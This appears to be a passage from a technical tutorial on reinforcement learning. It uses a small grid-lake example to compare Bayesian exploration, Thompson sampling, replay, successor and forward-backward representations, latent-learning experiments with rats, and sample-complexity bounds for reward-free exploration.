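The agent takes the action with the highest sum of expected Q-value and VPI. Suppose it is in cell 5 and unsure whether the Frisbee, worth 100, is in cell 6 or cell 8. Moving right has a Q-value of either 100 or 0, with an average of 50. Moving up has a Q-value of 81 in both cases, because an agent that knew the location could move up, return and collect the Frisbee on its third move. Learning that moving right is worth 100 would raise the agent's expectation by 19, from 81 to 100, and learning that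 it is worth 0 would change nothing. The VPI of moving right is therefore 9.5.

When the agent knows that all rewards are zero, it is certain that every $q_{s,a}$ is zero, so every expected value is zero too. The conditions $x<0$ and $x>0$ never hold, so the gain is always zero. VPI is therefore zero for every action in every state, and the agent's scores are all equal.

Dearden and colleagues' experiments show how much this way of exploring relies on reward. In one maze of 18 states, the agent earned 1 for delivering a flag to a goal and lost 10 for entering a trap. Nearly all the Bayesian agents collected more reward than prioritized sweeping, a standard model-based method that does not account for its own uncertainty. They did better because, after a few visits to the trap, they judged it probably bad and stopped exploring it. If they had known that every reward was zero, they would have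 had no reason to treat the trap differently from any other square.

### An unknown reward

In this example, the agent knows the map but not the reward. It believes that each visit to cell 6 or cell 8 may give a reward of 1, with an unknown probability for each cell, and it puts a separate Beta(1,1) prior on each probability. Neither cell ever gives a reward, so after $n$ visits to a cell, the posterior for that cell is Beta(1, $n+1$), and the agent expects an average reward of $1/(n+2)$ per visit.

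Many Bayesian agents choose their actions by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment and follows it, typically for one episode. It then updates its posterior and draws again. Cells 6 and 8 are equally far from the start, so this agent heads for the one with the higher probability in the environment it drew.

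Suppose it has been to cell 6 twenty times and never to cell 8. Its draw for cell 8 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds any given number $x$ with probability $1-x$. The draw for cell 6 comes from Beta(1,21), whose mean is 1/22. Averaging $1-x$ over that distribution gives 21/22, and the agent goes to cell 8 about 95% of the time. In general, after $n$ zeros from cell 6 and $m$ from cell 8, it chooses cell 8 with probability

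$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+2}$$

The agent therefore tends to go where it has been less often, without any exploration bonus, and over many episodes its visits even out.

The Thompson sampling rule contains only one objective, reward, although Sajid and colleagues describe it as pursuing information gain as well. The rule doesn't measure what the agent would learn from visiting a cell. The agent favors untried cells only because some of the environments it draws have large rewards there. If it knows that all rewards are zero, every environment it draws has zero rewards, so the rule gives it no reason to favor untried cells, even if large parts of the map are still unknown.

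### What ends the search

The agent keeps searching even as its estimates shrink. After 1,000 zeros from each cell, it expects about one reward in a thousand visits, but it is still choosing between two cells with the same poor prospects, and any chance of a reward is better than none. With 2,099 zeros from cell 6 and 99 from cell 8, it picks cell 8 with probability 21/22, the same as with 20 zeros from cell 6 and none from cell 8. As with a reward of one millionth for the Frisbee, the size of the estimates does not matter as long as their order can still change.

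This changes if another cell, equally far away, reliably gives a reward of 0.1. The draw for a cell with $n$ zeros exceeds 0.1 with probability $0.9^{n+1}$, which is 11% after 20 zeros and less than 0.5% after 50. The shrinking estimates now matter because the agent can compare them with a fixed reward. An avoidable penalty has the same effect. If moving is penalized and standing still is not, the agent will eventually stop visiting cells that never give a reward.

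A Bayes-optimal agent may even stop before it has tried everything. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that reliably provides a reward of 21. A neighbouring bush is better in 10% of cases, but crawling there reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. If the caterpillar discounts the future steeply, its best policy is to eat the weed and never find out whether the bush is better. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that Thompson sampling does badly in such cases because it can keep looking for a slightly better option when it would do better to settle for a good one. The tutorial describes a "satisficing" variant that looks only for an action close enough to the best. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) develops this variant for problems where finding the best action is not worth the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, a satisficing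 agent could stop searching the lake after 19 zeros from each cell, when it expects a reward of less than 0.05 from either.

The agent can also stop searching because it concludes that there is no reward to find, but only if its prior allows that conclusion. If it believes that each cell always gives the same reward, then after one zero from each of the two cells it knows that all rewards are zero and becomes indifferent. A less confident prior might give each cell a 50% chance of being permanently empty and otherwise use Beta(1,1). After 20 zeros from a cell, the agent assigns probability 21/22 to that cell being empty. After 20 zeros from both, about 91% of its Thompson draws contain no reward anywhere, and its tie-breaking rule chooses the moves in those episodes. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would keep walking to one of the two cells in every episode, because the trip carries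 no penalty and the probability of a reward is still above zero.

### Three ways to act on the same posterior

A Bayes-optimal agent and a Thompson sampling agent can behave differently even when they have the same beliefs. Zintgraf and colleagues show this in a grid world where the goal is in an unknown cell of a marked area. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order. The Thompson sampling agent picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route to it and, if the goal isn't there, picks another, often crossing ground it has already searched. In 15-step episodes, the Bayes-optimal agent matched the performance of an agent that knew the goal's location by the second episode, while the Thompson sampling agent needed six episodes.

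*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2020) classes Thompson sampling as myopic because it does not look ahead to what the agent will learn. *Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) explains more specifically that a Thompson sampler cannot learn to take actions whose only purpose is to gain information, such as asking a question or consulting a map, because it always does what would be best in some fully known environment.

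Suppose the agent on the lake could use one move to ask where the Frisbee is. In a single episode with a Frisbee worth 100, asking and then walking there is worth $0.9 \times 81 = 72.9$, while guessing is worth 40.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent asks. The Thompson sampler never asks, however many episodes it plays, because it has already drawn an environment in which the Frisbee has a definite location, and in that environment asking only wastes a move. A Bayes-optimal agent that knows the Frisbee is worth nothing has no reason to ask either. More generally, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where this raises expected future reward.

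A third method is to draw many environments, solve each one and average the Q-values. Dearden and colleagues score each action by adding its VPI to this average. Sajid and colleagues call their agent's method Thompson sampling, but the agent draws 50 environments and acts on the averaged Q-values, without adding VPI. Averaging removes much of the randomness that drives exploration in true Thompson sampling.

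It also makes waiting look too attractive. Each Q-value in the average is the optimal value for an agent that knows which environment it is in. Ambrogioni points out that the average is therefore an upper bound on what an uncertain agent can achieve. In cell 5, as calculated above, moving right or down has an average Q-value of 50 and moving back has 81, so the agent steps back to cell 2 or 4. From there, returning to cell 5 has an average Q-value of 90, so the agent returns and then steps back again. If it plans without regard to the time limit, it repeats this until the episode ends, learns nothing and does the same in the next episode. Adding VPI raises the score for moving right only to 59.5, so the agent still moves back.

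If this agent could ask about the Frisbee, it would ask in cell 5, where asking has an average Q-value of 90. But an action that did nothing for one move would have the same Q-value, so the agent would ask only by accident. Averaging over a limited number of draws can also break the circle. With separate Beta(1,1) priors on the two cells, moving on has an average Q-value of 0.50 and stepping back has 0.54, and chance differences among 50 draws can reverse this small gap.

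| How the agent chooses | All rewards known to be zero | Rewards unknown, only zeros so far | Asks where a valuable Frisbee is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | indifferent | visits cells 6 and 8 equally often | yes |
| Thompson sampling | indifferent | usually visits the cell it has tried less | never |
| Averaged Q-values | indifferent | may circle around cell 5 | only by accident |

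### The prior decides

The second column of this table is the same for all three methods, and all three use Bayes' rule the same way in every column. In the third column, the agent explores because it believes an untried cell might give a reward. Amin and colleagues likewise stress that a Bayes-optimal agent does not value a gain in certainty for its own sake. An agent would do so only if information gain were itself a goal, as it is in active inference.

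The prior can also discourage exploration. Suppose the agent believes that each cell gives a penalty of 1 per visit, instead of a reward, with an unknown probability that again has a Beta(1,1) prior. No cell ever gives a penalty, and the agent has spent twenty moves in cell 1. If it now samples a penalty probability for cell 1 and another for an untried cell, the untried cell's is higher with probability 21/22. The agent therefore usually prefers the cell it knows, although the data and the updating are the same as before.

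A prior can rule out the truth. If an agent is certain that either cell 6 or cell 8 always gives a reward of 100, it assigns zero probability to a lake without reward. Once it has received a zero from both cells, it has observed something it considered impossible, and it can't compute a posterior because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Designers avoid this by leaving some probability for unexpected outcomes, and how much they leave determines how long the agent keeps looking. A report that a Bayesian agent explored without reward is hard to interpret unless it also includes the agent's initial beliefs about rewards.

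## What can each agent use when a reward arrives later?

Suppose a Q-learning agent and a Bayesian model-based agent have each spent a few hundred episodes on a lake where every reward was zero. The designer then puts a Frisbee worth 100 in cell 6 and leaves the reward for the hole in cell 8 at zero. What each agent does next depends on what it kept from those episodes.

### Q-learning starts from scratch

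The Q-learning agent's table still contains only zeros, so it has no advantage over an agent that has never seen the lake. It first has to reach cell 6 by chance, which takes about two and a half episodes on average if it breaks ties at random.

Suppose the agent always happens to reach the Frisbee through cells 2 and 3. With the learning rate of 0.5 and discount factor of 0.99 that Sajid and colleagues used, its Q-values change as follows:

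| Visits to the Frisbee | Right from cell 1 | Right from cell 2 | Down from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 24.75 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 49.5 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 30.63 | 68.06 | 93.75 |
| True Q-value | 98.01 | 99 | 100 |

After the first visit, cell 3 is the only cell where the agent has a reason to prefer one move over another. Value moves back one cell per visit and reaches the start after the third. From then on, the agent can walk straight to the Frisbee. A route of 30 moves would take 30 such visits, and the early ones would depend largely on luck.

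### The model-based agent replans

The Bayesian agent has kept counts of where its moves led, so if the designer tells it about the new reward, it can plan before it moves. One method is value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of every cell from the values of its neighbours. If the counts leave little doubt about the layout, the first sweep gives cells 3 and 5 a value of 100, the second gives cells 2 and 4 a value of 99, and the third gives cells 1 and 7 a value of 98.01. Value spreads backwards here too, but the sweeps take no moves on the ice, so the agent reaches the Frisbee in its first episode.

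If nobody tells the agent about the reward, it has to find it itself, and the zeros it has already seen then make it slow to raise its estimate. The earlier agent had a Beta(1,1) prior on the chance of a reward in each cell. After 20 zeros from each, a single reward from cell 6 changes its posterior there from Beta(1,21) to Beta(2,21), so it expects a reward on about 2 visits in 23, even if cell 6 now gives one every time. A Thompson sampling agent would return to cell 6 in the next episode with a probability of only about 74%. The agent counts the old zeros as evidence about the new situation because, in its model, the lake never changes.

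Either way, the agent can plan a route only from moves it has tried, so its behaviour before the reward appears limits the routes it can plan afterwards.

### Stored and relabelled transitions

A Q-learning agent could do much better if it stored every move as a record of the cell, the action and the next cell. When the designer announces the reward, a program can relabel the records, attaching a reward of 100 to each move that ended in cell 6 and 0 to the rest. The agent then replays the records, applying the usual Q-learning update to each one as if it had just made the move.

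If the agent replays the direct route backwards from the Frisbee, one pass at a learning rate of 0.5 gives the three moves Q-values of 50, 24.75 and 12.25. The agent can now find its way from the start, which took three real visits before. After ten passes, the Q-value of moving down from cell 3 is 99.9. On slippery ice, records of the same move show different outcomes, and replay averages over them in proportion to how often each occurred. With enough passes and a gradually shrinking learning rate, the agent reaches the Q-values it would get by estimating the transition probabilities from the same records and planning with those estimates.

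Relabelling works only if the records contain everything the reward depends on. If the value of the Frisbee depended on the time of day and the agent had stored only cells and actions, nobody could attach the right rewards afterwards. Somebody must also know the new reward rule. An agent that only finds the Frisbee by chance might have one record of moving down from cell 3 with a reward of 100, and 20 older records of the same move with a reward of 0. Replaying them unchanged pulls the Q-value towards their average of about 4.8. The agent would still go to cell 6 if everything else gave zero, but would prefer a reliable reward of 5 at the same distance.

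### Rats in a maze without food

Psychologists argued about a similar difference long before reinforcement learning existed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that the first half of the twentieth century was dominated by stimulus-response theories, which held that learning strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. In many versions this required a reward, called reinforcement, so they predicted that a rat would learn little from a maze without food. Edward Tolman thought that rats instead built something like a map as they explored.

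In 1929, H. C. Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of six units, one trial a day. The first group found food at the end every day, the second from the third day on, and the third from the seventh day on. Until then, the second and third groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after the trial. In *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of such experiments, Croake (1973) reports that the rats that had found no food in the maze entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they had found food, they made almost as few errors as the rats that had found it from the first day. Blodgett called this latent learning, because the rats had learned something that their behaviour did not yet show.

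Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups of rats and a maze of 14 units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from the eleventh day on. Even without food, the second and third groups improved somewhat. When the third group began to find food, its errors fell sharply and it did at least as well as the group that had always found it. A Q-learning agent whose table started with all zeros would have needed at least 14 rewarded runs before any value reached the first choice in this maze.

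Other experimenters separated exploration from reward more carefully. Croake describes a 1940 experiment by Buxton in which rats explored a 12-unit maze for three nights. Buxton put them in and took them out at different points so that they would not associate the food box with leaving. He then made them hungry, let them eat a few bites in the food box and moved them to the start. The rats that had explored the maze found their way back to the food better than those that had not. The procedure is close to giving a model-based agent the reward's location and letting it plan.

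Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained rats in a Y-shaped maze with food on the left and water on the right. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty during training and made two trips to each side a day for seven days. When the experimenters then made some rats hungry and others thirsty, the hungry rats went left more often and the thirsty ones went right more often. But Croake adds that when the experimenters made the hungry rats thirsty and the thirsty rats hungry the next day, the rats did not switch sides. A model-based agent with a complete map would have switched at once.

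### Did the rats have a map?

Some attempts to repeat Blodgett's result failed. Croake blames two failures from the 1940s on using dry food instead of wet mash, and lists five successful studies besides Blodgett's. He concludes that latent learning occurs even when experimenters control for hidden rewards.

The main objection was that the rats might have received hidden rewards. In 1951, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl rebuilt Blodgett's maze and let hungry rats explore it without food or water. After two days, the rats already tended to avoid the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escaping from a dead end is itself rewarding. In their view, such small rewards make the habit of taking the correct path slightly stronger than the habit of turning into a blind alley. When food appears, it multiplies the strength of both habits, so the difference between them grows and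 errors fall suddenly. This explains the sudden drop without assuming that the rats learned a map. In reinforcement learning terms, the rats' table already contained some nonzero values when the food arrived.

Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested the role of blind alleys with 77 rats. In each of three experiments, some rats explored the test maze for six hours over two days, while others spent the same time in a smaller maze. In the first experiment, the test maze had blind alleys, and the explorers later did better at finding food. In the second, the explorers saw only the correct path, and Jensen added the blind alleys afterwards. In the third, the maze was an open network with no blind alleys. The explorers had no advantage in the second or third experiment.

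Jensen concluded that the rats had mostly learned to avoid blind alleys because they had tired of them. His results are hard for Tolman to explain, since rats with a map should have benefited from knowing the correct path. But Jensen found the design of the second experiment unclear, and a map is less useful in an open network where many routes lead to the food.

Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that errors about this research persisted. He objects to the claims that the experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and that a cognitive map is the only explanation. Researchers also disagree about what Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that it was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, not a claim about a representation in the animal's head.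 As evidence, he notes that Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career. The experiments are good evidence that rats keep something useful from exploration without food, but they don't show what form it takes.

### People who learned the rewards last

In 2010, Jan Gläscher and colleagues tried a similar design with people and compared their choices with those of model-free and model-based learners. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the participants first learned which states followed which choices, without any reward, and only then found out what the outcomes were worth. A model-free learner can only guess on its first choice after that, while a model-based learner can work out the best option. The participants' early choices fit the model-based learner better, but this advantage soon declined as they gained experience with the rewards.

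The model-based learner corrects itself using the state prediction error, which measures how unexpected the next state was. The model-free learner uses the reward prediction error, which in Q-learning is the term in square brackets in the update. With a table of zeros and no reward, the reward prediction error is always zero, but the state prediction error can still be nonzero.

*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, a brain imaging study with 28 participants, found that state prediction errors matched activity in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, while reward prediction errors matched activity in the ventral striatum. This looks like evidence for two separate learning systems, but an earlier study casts doubt on a purely model-free system in the ventral striatum. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal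 prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that the signal there reflected both model-based and model-free predictions, in a mixture that matched the one that best explained people's choices.

### The successor representation

In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed a way of storing experience that lies between a table of values and a full model. The successor representation stores how often an agent that follows a certain policy can expect to visit each state in the future, counting later visits for less. Since rewards on the lake come from entering a cell, it is convenient to count entries:

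$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+1}=s') \,\Big|\, s_0=s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the agent enters cell $s'$ and 0 otherwise. If $r(s')$ is the reward for entering $s'$, the value of a cell is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\,r(s')$$

Suppose that, before there was any reward, the agent's policy was to move from cell 1 through cell 2 to cell 5 and then go right or down with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, the relevant part of the table is:

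| From | Entries into cell 2 | Entries into cell 5 | Entries into cell 6 | Entries into cell 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the Frisbee appears in cell 6, the agent multiplies the third column by 100. This gives values of 49 for cell 1, 49.5 for cell 2 and 50 for cell 5. If entering cell 5 also carried a penalty of 10, the value of cell 1 would fall by 9.9 to 39.1. The agent can compute both results without making new moves or planning.

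The agent can learn this table in much the same way as Q-learning learns values. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the whole row for $s$:

$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s'} + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s'}$ is a row with 1 in the position for cell $s'$ and 0 everywhere else. This row takes the place of the reward. Each column is therefore a value function for an imaginary reward of 1 in one cell, and the agent learns all of them even though every actual reward is zero.

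The drawback is that the values are those of the old policy. The value of cell 1 is 49 for an agent that chooses at random in cell 5, but under the best policy it would be 98.01. The agent can improve if it stores a separate row for each action. In cell 5, the row for moving right has a 1 under cell 6 and the row for moving down has a 0, so the agent now goes right. Here, choosing the best action in each cell this way gives a shortest route.

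A record of expected future visits would not be enough if the old policy had been to move left everywhere, because the agent would expect to bump into the left-hand wall indefinitely. Only cells 3 and 5 would have an action with a nonzero entry for cell 6, so in cell 1 all four actions would still look worthless. With a full map of the lake, the agent could work out the whole route. A map is also easier to correct when the layout changes, because a new wall affects only a few transitions but can change many expected future visits.

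*Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the idea to problems with too many states for a table. The agent predicts future totals of chosen features, such as distance travelled or energy used, and can then evaluate its policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of them. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out two limits. First, someone has to choose the features in advance and may leave out something important. Second, evaluating old policies quickly does not directly yield the best policy for a new reward. An agent with several stored policies can partly overcome the second limit by taking, in each state, the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but may still be worse than the best possible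 policy.

### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations in 2021 to avoid both limits. The agent learns a whole family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers $z$ that serves as a code for a task. It also learns two functions, usually neural networks. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent is likely to go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $z$. The backward function $B(s')$ describes each state as a possible destination. Training adjusts them so that their product approximates the successor representation:

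$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the agent's data that comes from state $s'$. Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding over all states gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')$$

The policy for code $z$ takes the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. If the agent sets $z = z_r$, the policy therefore takes the best action according to its own Q-values. If the approximation is exact, this policy is optimal for the new reward.

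On the lake, nine numbers per code are enough for an exact version. $B$ can then label the nine cells, and $F$ supplies a successor table for every task code. When the Frisbee appears in cell 6, the agent calculates a code that points only to that cell and follows the matching policy. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent needs no further practice or training once it has the reward. Large problems have far more states than the code has numbers, so the policies are only approximately optimal.

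Chen, Hung and colleagues tested how well this works when users want different trade-offs between several goals. Their main tasks used simulated walking, running and hopping robots, with up to five objectives such as speed and low energy use. They trained each method for 3 million steps and averaged results over five random seeds. They also counted how often one method did at least as well as another across 500 random weightings of the objectives. The original forward-backward method almost never did as well as their variant on any of these tasks.

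However, the variant has the advantage of seeing the rewards for the separate objectives during training. It uses them to choose task codes and to correct its Q-values, whereas the original method draws its codes at random. Chen, Hung and colleagues suggest that random codes often represent tasks unlike those that users will ask for, and that exploration without reward neglects states that matter for those tasks. Because only the original method trains without reward, the comparison shows the benefit of knowing something about the later rewards.

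This knowledge also helped with objectives absent from training. The team trained both methods on a hopping robot with two objectives and then, without retraining, added others such as jump height. The variant adapted well, but the original did not. In another test, the variant trained only on weightings that counted a single objective or all of them equally. It lost little performance on other weightings, while the two strongest competing methods declined noticeably.

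Both versions still depend on the data they collect. Chen, Hung and colleagues say exploration is a key limitation, especially in complex environments or where rewards are rare. In an extreme case on the lake, cell 6 never appears in the agent's data, so a reward there adds nothing to $z_r$. The code is then zero, and every action looks equally good.

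## How can an agent be made to explore well without a reward?

An agent can plan only with moves it has tried, so its data must cover every place where a reward might later appear. To get such data, designers usually add an exploration bonus, an artificial reward that the agent computes for itself when it visits something new or uncertain. The bonus may depend on how often the agent has made a move, how badly it predicted the outcome, or how much the predictions of several of its models differ.

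### Counting visits

A count bonus shrinks with $n(s,a)$, the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. A common choice is $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets the size, because the error of an average shrinks at the same rate. With this bonus, the zero-reward update of Q-learning becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

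A table of zeros now changes from the first move, but this isn't enough to make the agent explore. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent first bumps into the left-hand wall. The entry for "left" in cell 1 rises from 0 to 0.5, while the entries for the three untried moves stay at 0. A greedy agent therefore keeps bumping into the wall, as it did with starting values of −1. The bonus works only if untried moves also start with high values.

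Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in UCBZero, a form of optimistic Q-learning with the reward set to zero. Each episode has $H$ steps, and the agent keeps a separate table for each step $h$. Every entry starts at $H$, the most an agent could collect in an episode if each move gave a reward of at most 1. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, it updates

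$$\bar Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\bar Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_t\left[\bar V_{h+1}(s') + 2b_t\right]$$

$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}, \qquad b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3(\log N + \iota)}{t}}$$

Here $\bar V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest entry for the next state, capped at $H$, $c$ is a constant, and $N$ is the number of tasks the agent will face later. The term $\iota$ is the logarithm of $SAHK/p$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $K$ the number of episodes and $p$ the permitted probability of failure. The agent always takes the action with the highest entry. An entry stays high while its action leads towards other actions that the agent has seldom tried, as in Koenig's analysis of optimistic starting values.

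In an environment without reward, every true value is zero, so each entry in this table is entirely error. Zhang, Ma and Singla prove that, with high probability, the agent's estimate for any of the $N$ later tasks exceeds what its policy would earn by no more than the matching entry. Lowering the entries therefore reduces the largest error the agent could make on a task that has not yet been specified.

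Once the tasks are known, the agent replays its stored moves with rewards attached, again using Q-learning but with half the bonus. With probability at least $1-p$, it finds a policy for each task whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of exploration episodes this takes is at most on the order of

$$\frac{(\log N + \iota)\,H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a single task, the leading terms match those for the version of the algorithm that sees the reward throughout learning. Zhang, Ma and Singla infer that exploiting what the agent already knows may not speed up learning at all, and matters only if the reward earned during learning counts.

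They also prove that the data would work with other planning methods. After $K$ episodes, the agent has taken every action in state $s$ at step $h$ at least on the order of $K\delta^2/(H^2SA)$ times, where $\delta$ is the highest probability of reaching $s$ at that step under any policy.

### R-MAX without a reward

R-MAX, a model-based algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, covers the states by assuming rewards where it lacks data. Jin and colleagues analysed a version for environments without reward. A state at a given step counts as known once the agent has taken every action there $m$ times. The agent plans as if known states gave a reward of 0 and unknown ones gave 1 on every step from its arrival to the end of the episode. Its best plan is therefore to reach an unknown state as early and as reliably as it can, which is similar to what the map-keeping agent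 of Koenig and Simmons does.

The agent can visit unknown states only a limited number of times before they become known. After enough episodes, even its best plan for reaching an unknown state seldom succeeds, so no other policy can reach one often either. The states that remain unknown therefore hardly affect any later task.

The proven upper bound is high, on the order of $H^{11}S^2A/(\varepsilon^3 p)$ episodes, though R-MAX may need fewer in practice. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by eight, compared with four for UCBZero. Cutting the failure probability $p$ from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten, whereas UCBZero's bound depends on $p$ only logarithmically.

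### A reward for reaching each state

Jin and colleagues designed a more efficient method that uses many small tasks instead of one bonus. The first three steps below are the exploration phase. The last two are the planning phase, during which the agent may no longer act in the environment.

1. Pick a state $s$ and a step $h$, and invent a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach $s$ at that step. Run EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward for a fixed number of episodes and keep every policy it used.
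2. Alter these policies so that they act at random once they reach $s$ at step $h$. The data will then include every action there.
3. Do the same for all other states and steps, and pool the policies. For each of a large number of new episodes, draw one policy from the pool at random, follow it and store the moves.
4. Estimate each transition probability as a share of the stored outcomes.
5. When somebody names a reward, plan with the estimated transitions, for example by value iteration. Any number of rewards can follow, and none of them calls for new data.

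On the lake, with 9 cells and 15 time steps, the method's first step creates 135 rewards, one for each combination of cell and time step. The agent can never earn some of these, because no policy reaches cell 9, and none reaches cell 6 before time step 4, since the agent starts in cell 1 at time step 1 and needs three moves. On slippery ice, other combinations might be possible but so unlikely that the agent could never gather enough data about them.

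Jin and colleagues therefore call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with a probability of at least $\delta$, and their method guarantees good data only for these states. Neglecting the others loses little reward. If rewards are at most 1 per step, misjudging a state loses at most $H$, and the agent reaches each neglected state at a given step with a probability below $\delta$. The total loss over $S$ states and $H$ steps is then at most $SH^2\delta$, and setting $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ keeps it to half of the permitted error. On the lake with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent may ignore any cell that it has less than about a 1 in 40,000 chance of reaching at a given step, whatever its policy.

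For the significant states, no policy takes an action in a state more than $2SAH$ times as often as that action appears there in the stored data, a factor of 1,080 on the lake. The factor is large, but the bound holds for every policy at once, including the best policy for a reward not yet specified. Jin and colleagues show that the whole procedure needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

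Learning to reach each state separately is wasteful. Zhang, Ma and Singla point out that a single run of UCBZero could learn all the navigation policies by treating them as $N = SH$ tasks. For the lake, one run with an added factor of about $\log 135 \approx 5$ would replace 135 separate runs.

### The price of serving every reward

The bound of Jin and colleagues contains $S^2A$, while an agent given its one reward in advance needs only $SA$. With nine states and four actions, that is 324 instead of 36. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such results, describes the extra factor of $S$ as additional data collected at the start to cover the environment, which is worthwhile if many tasks share the data.

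An example shows where the factor comes from. On a windy lake, a certain move lands the agent in any of the nine cells with equal probability, and the agent has made this move 100 times. If the designer decided beforehand that four particular cells give a reward of 1, the agent needs to estimate only the move's average reward, and its estimate will typically be off by about 0.04. If somebody instead chooses the rewards after seeing the data, and gives a reward of 1 to exactly those cells that came up more often than expected, the estimate is too high by about 0.11. Reducing this error to 0.04 takes about eight times as many tries. In general, the multiple is roughly the number of possible next states.

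Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Their worst case has a state whose actions lead to many possible next states with almost equal probabilities. Doing well on each reward function depends on a different combination of the small deviations from equal probability, so an agent that does well on all of them must have learned every probability. Jin and colleagues then attach many copies of this state to the ends of a branching path. The agent must learn the probabilities for order $S$ states with order $S$ successors each, so the number of probabilities grows as $S^2$.

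Their proof uses a number of reward functions that grows exponentially with $S$. If there are only $N$ rewards and nobody chooses them based on the data, the agent needs only $N$ averages to all be accurate. The chance that any one average is far off falls exponentially with the number of tries, so keeping all $N$ accurate adds tries only in proportion to $\log N$. UCBZero's bound therefore has $\log N$ where Jin and colleagues' bound has an extra $S$. Ignoring constants, $\log N$ reaches 9 only when $N$ is about 8,100.

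Zhang, Ma and Singla also show that the $\log N$ factor is unavoidable when the agent sees only sample rewards for its stored moves and never learns the reward functions themselves. The agent must then estimate $N$ reward functions as well as the transitions, and no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

Linear models describe each state and action by $d$ known numbers, called features, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) give a method that can handle any number of rewards after on the order of $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. They also prove that even a single reward, known from the start, can require on the order of $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Apart from the powers of $H$, handling every reward therefore takes no more episodes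 than handling one in the worst case. This differs from the tabular case, where a known reward lets the agent concentrate on the transitions that lead to it. In the worst linear model, the agent has to explore every direction in the feature space even when it knows the reward.

### The state of the bounds

Later work mostly reduced the dependence on $H$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) dropped the invented tasks. The agent computes an upper bound on the error of its Q-values that holds for every policy and reward. It always heads for where this bound is largest, and stops when the bound at the start of the episode is below $\varepsilon/2$. Pierre Ménard and colleagues then removed another factor of $H$ by using a bonus that shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

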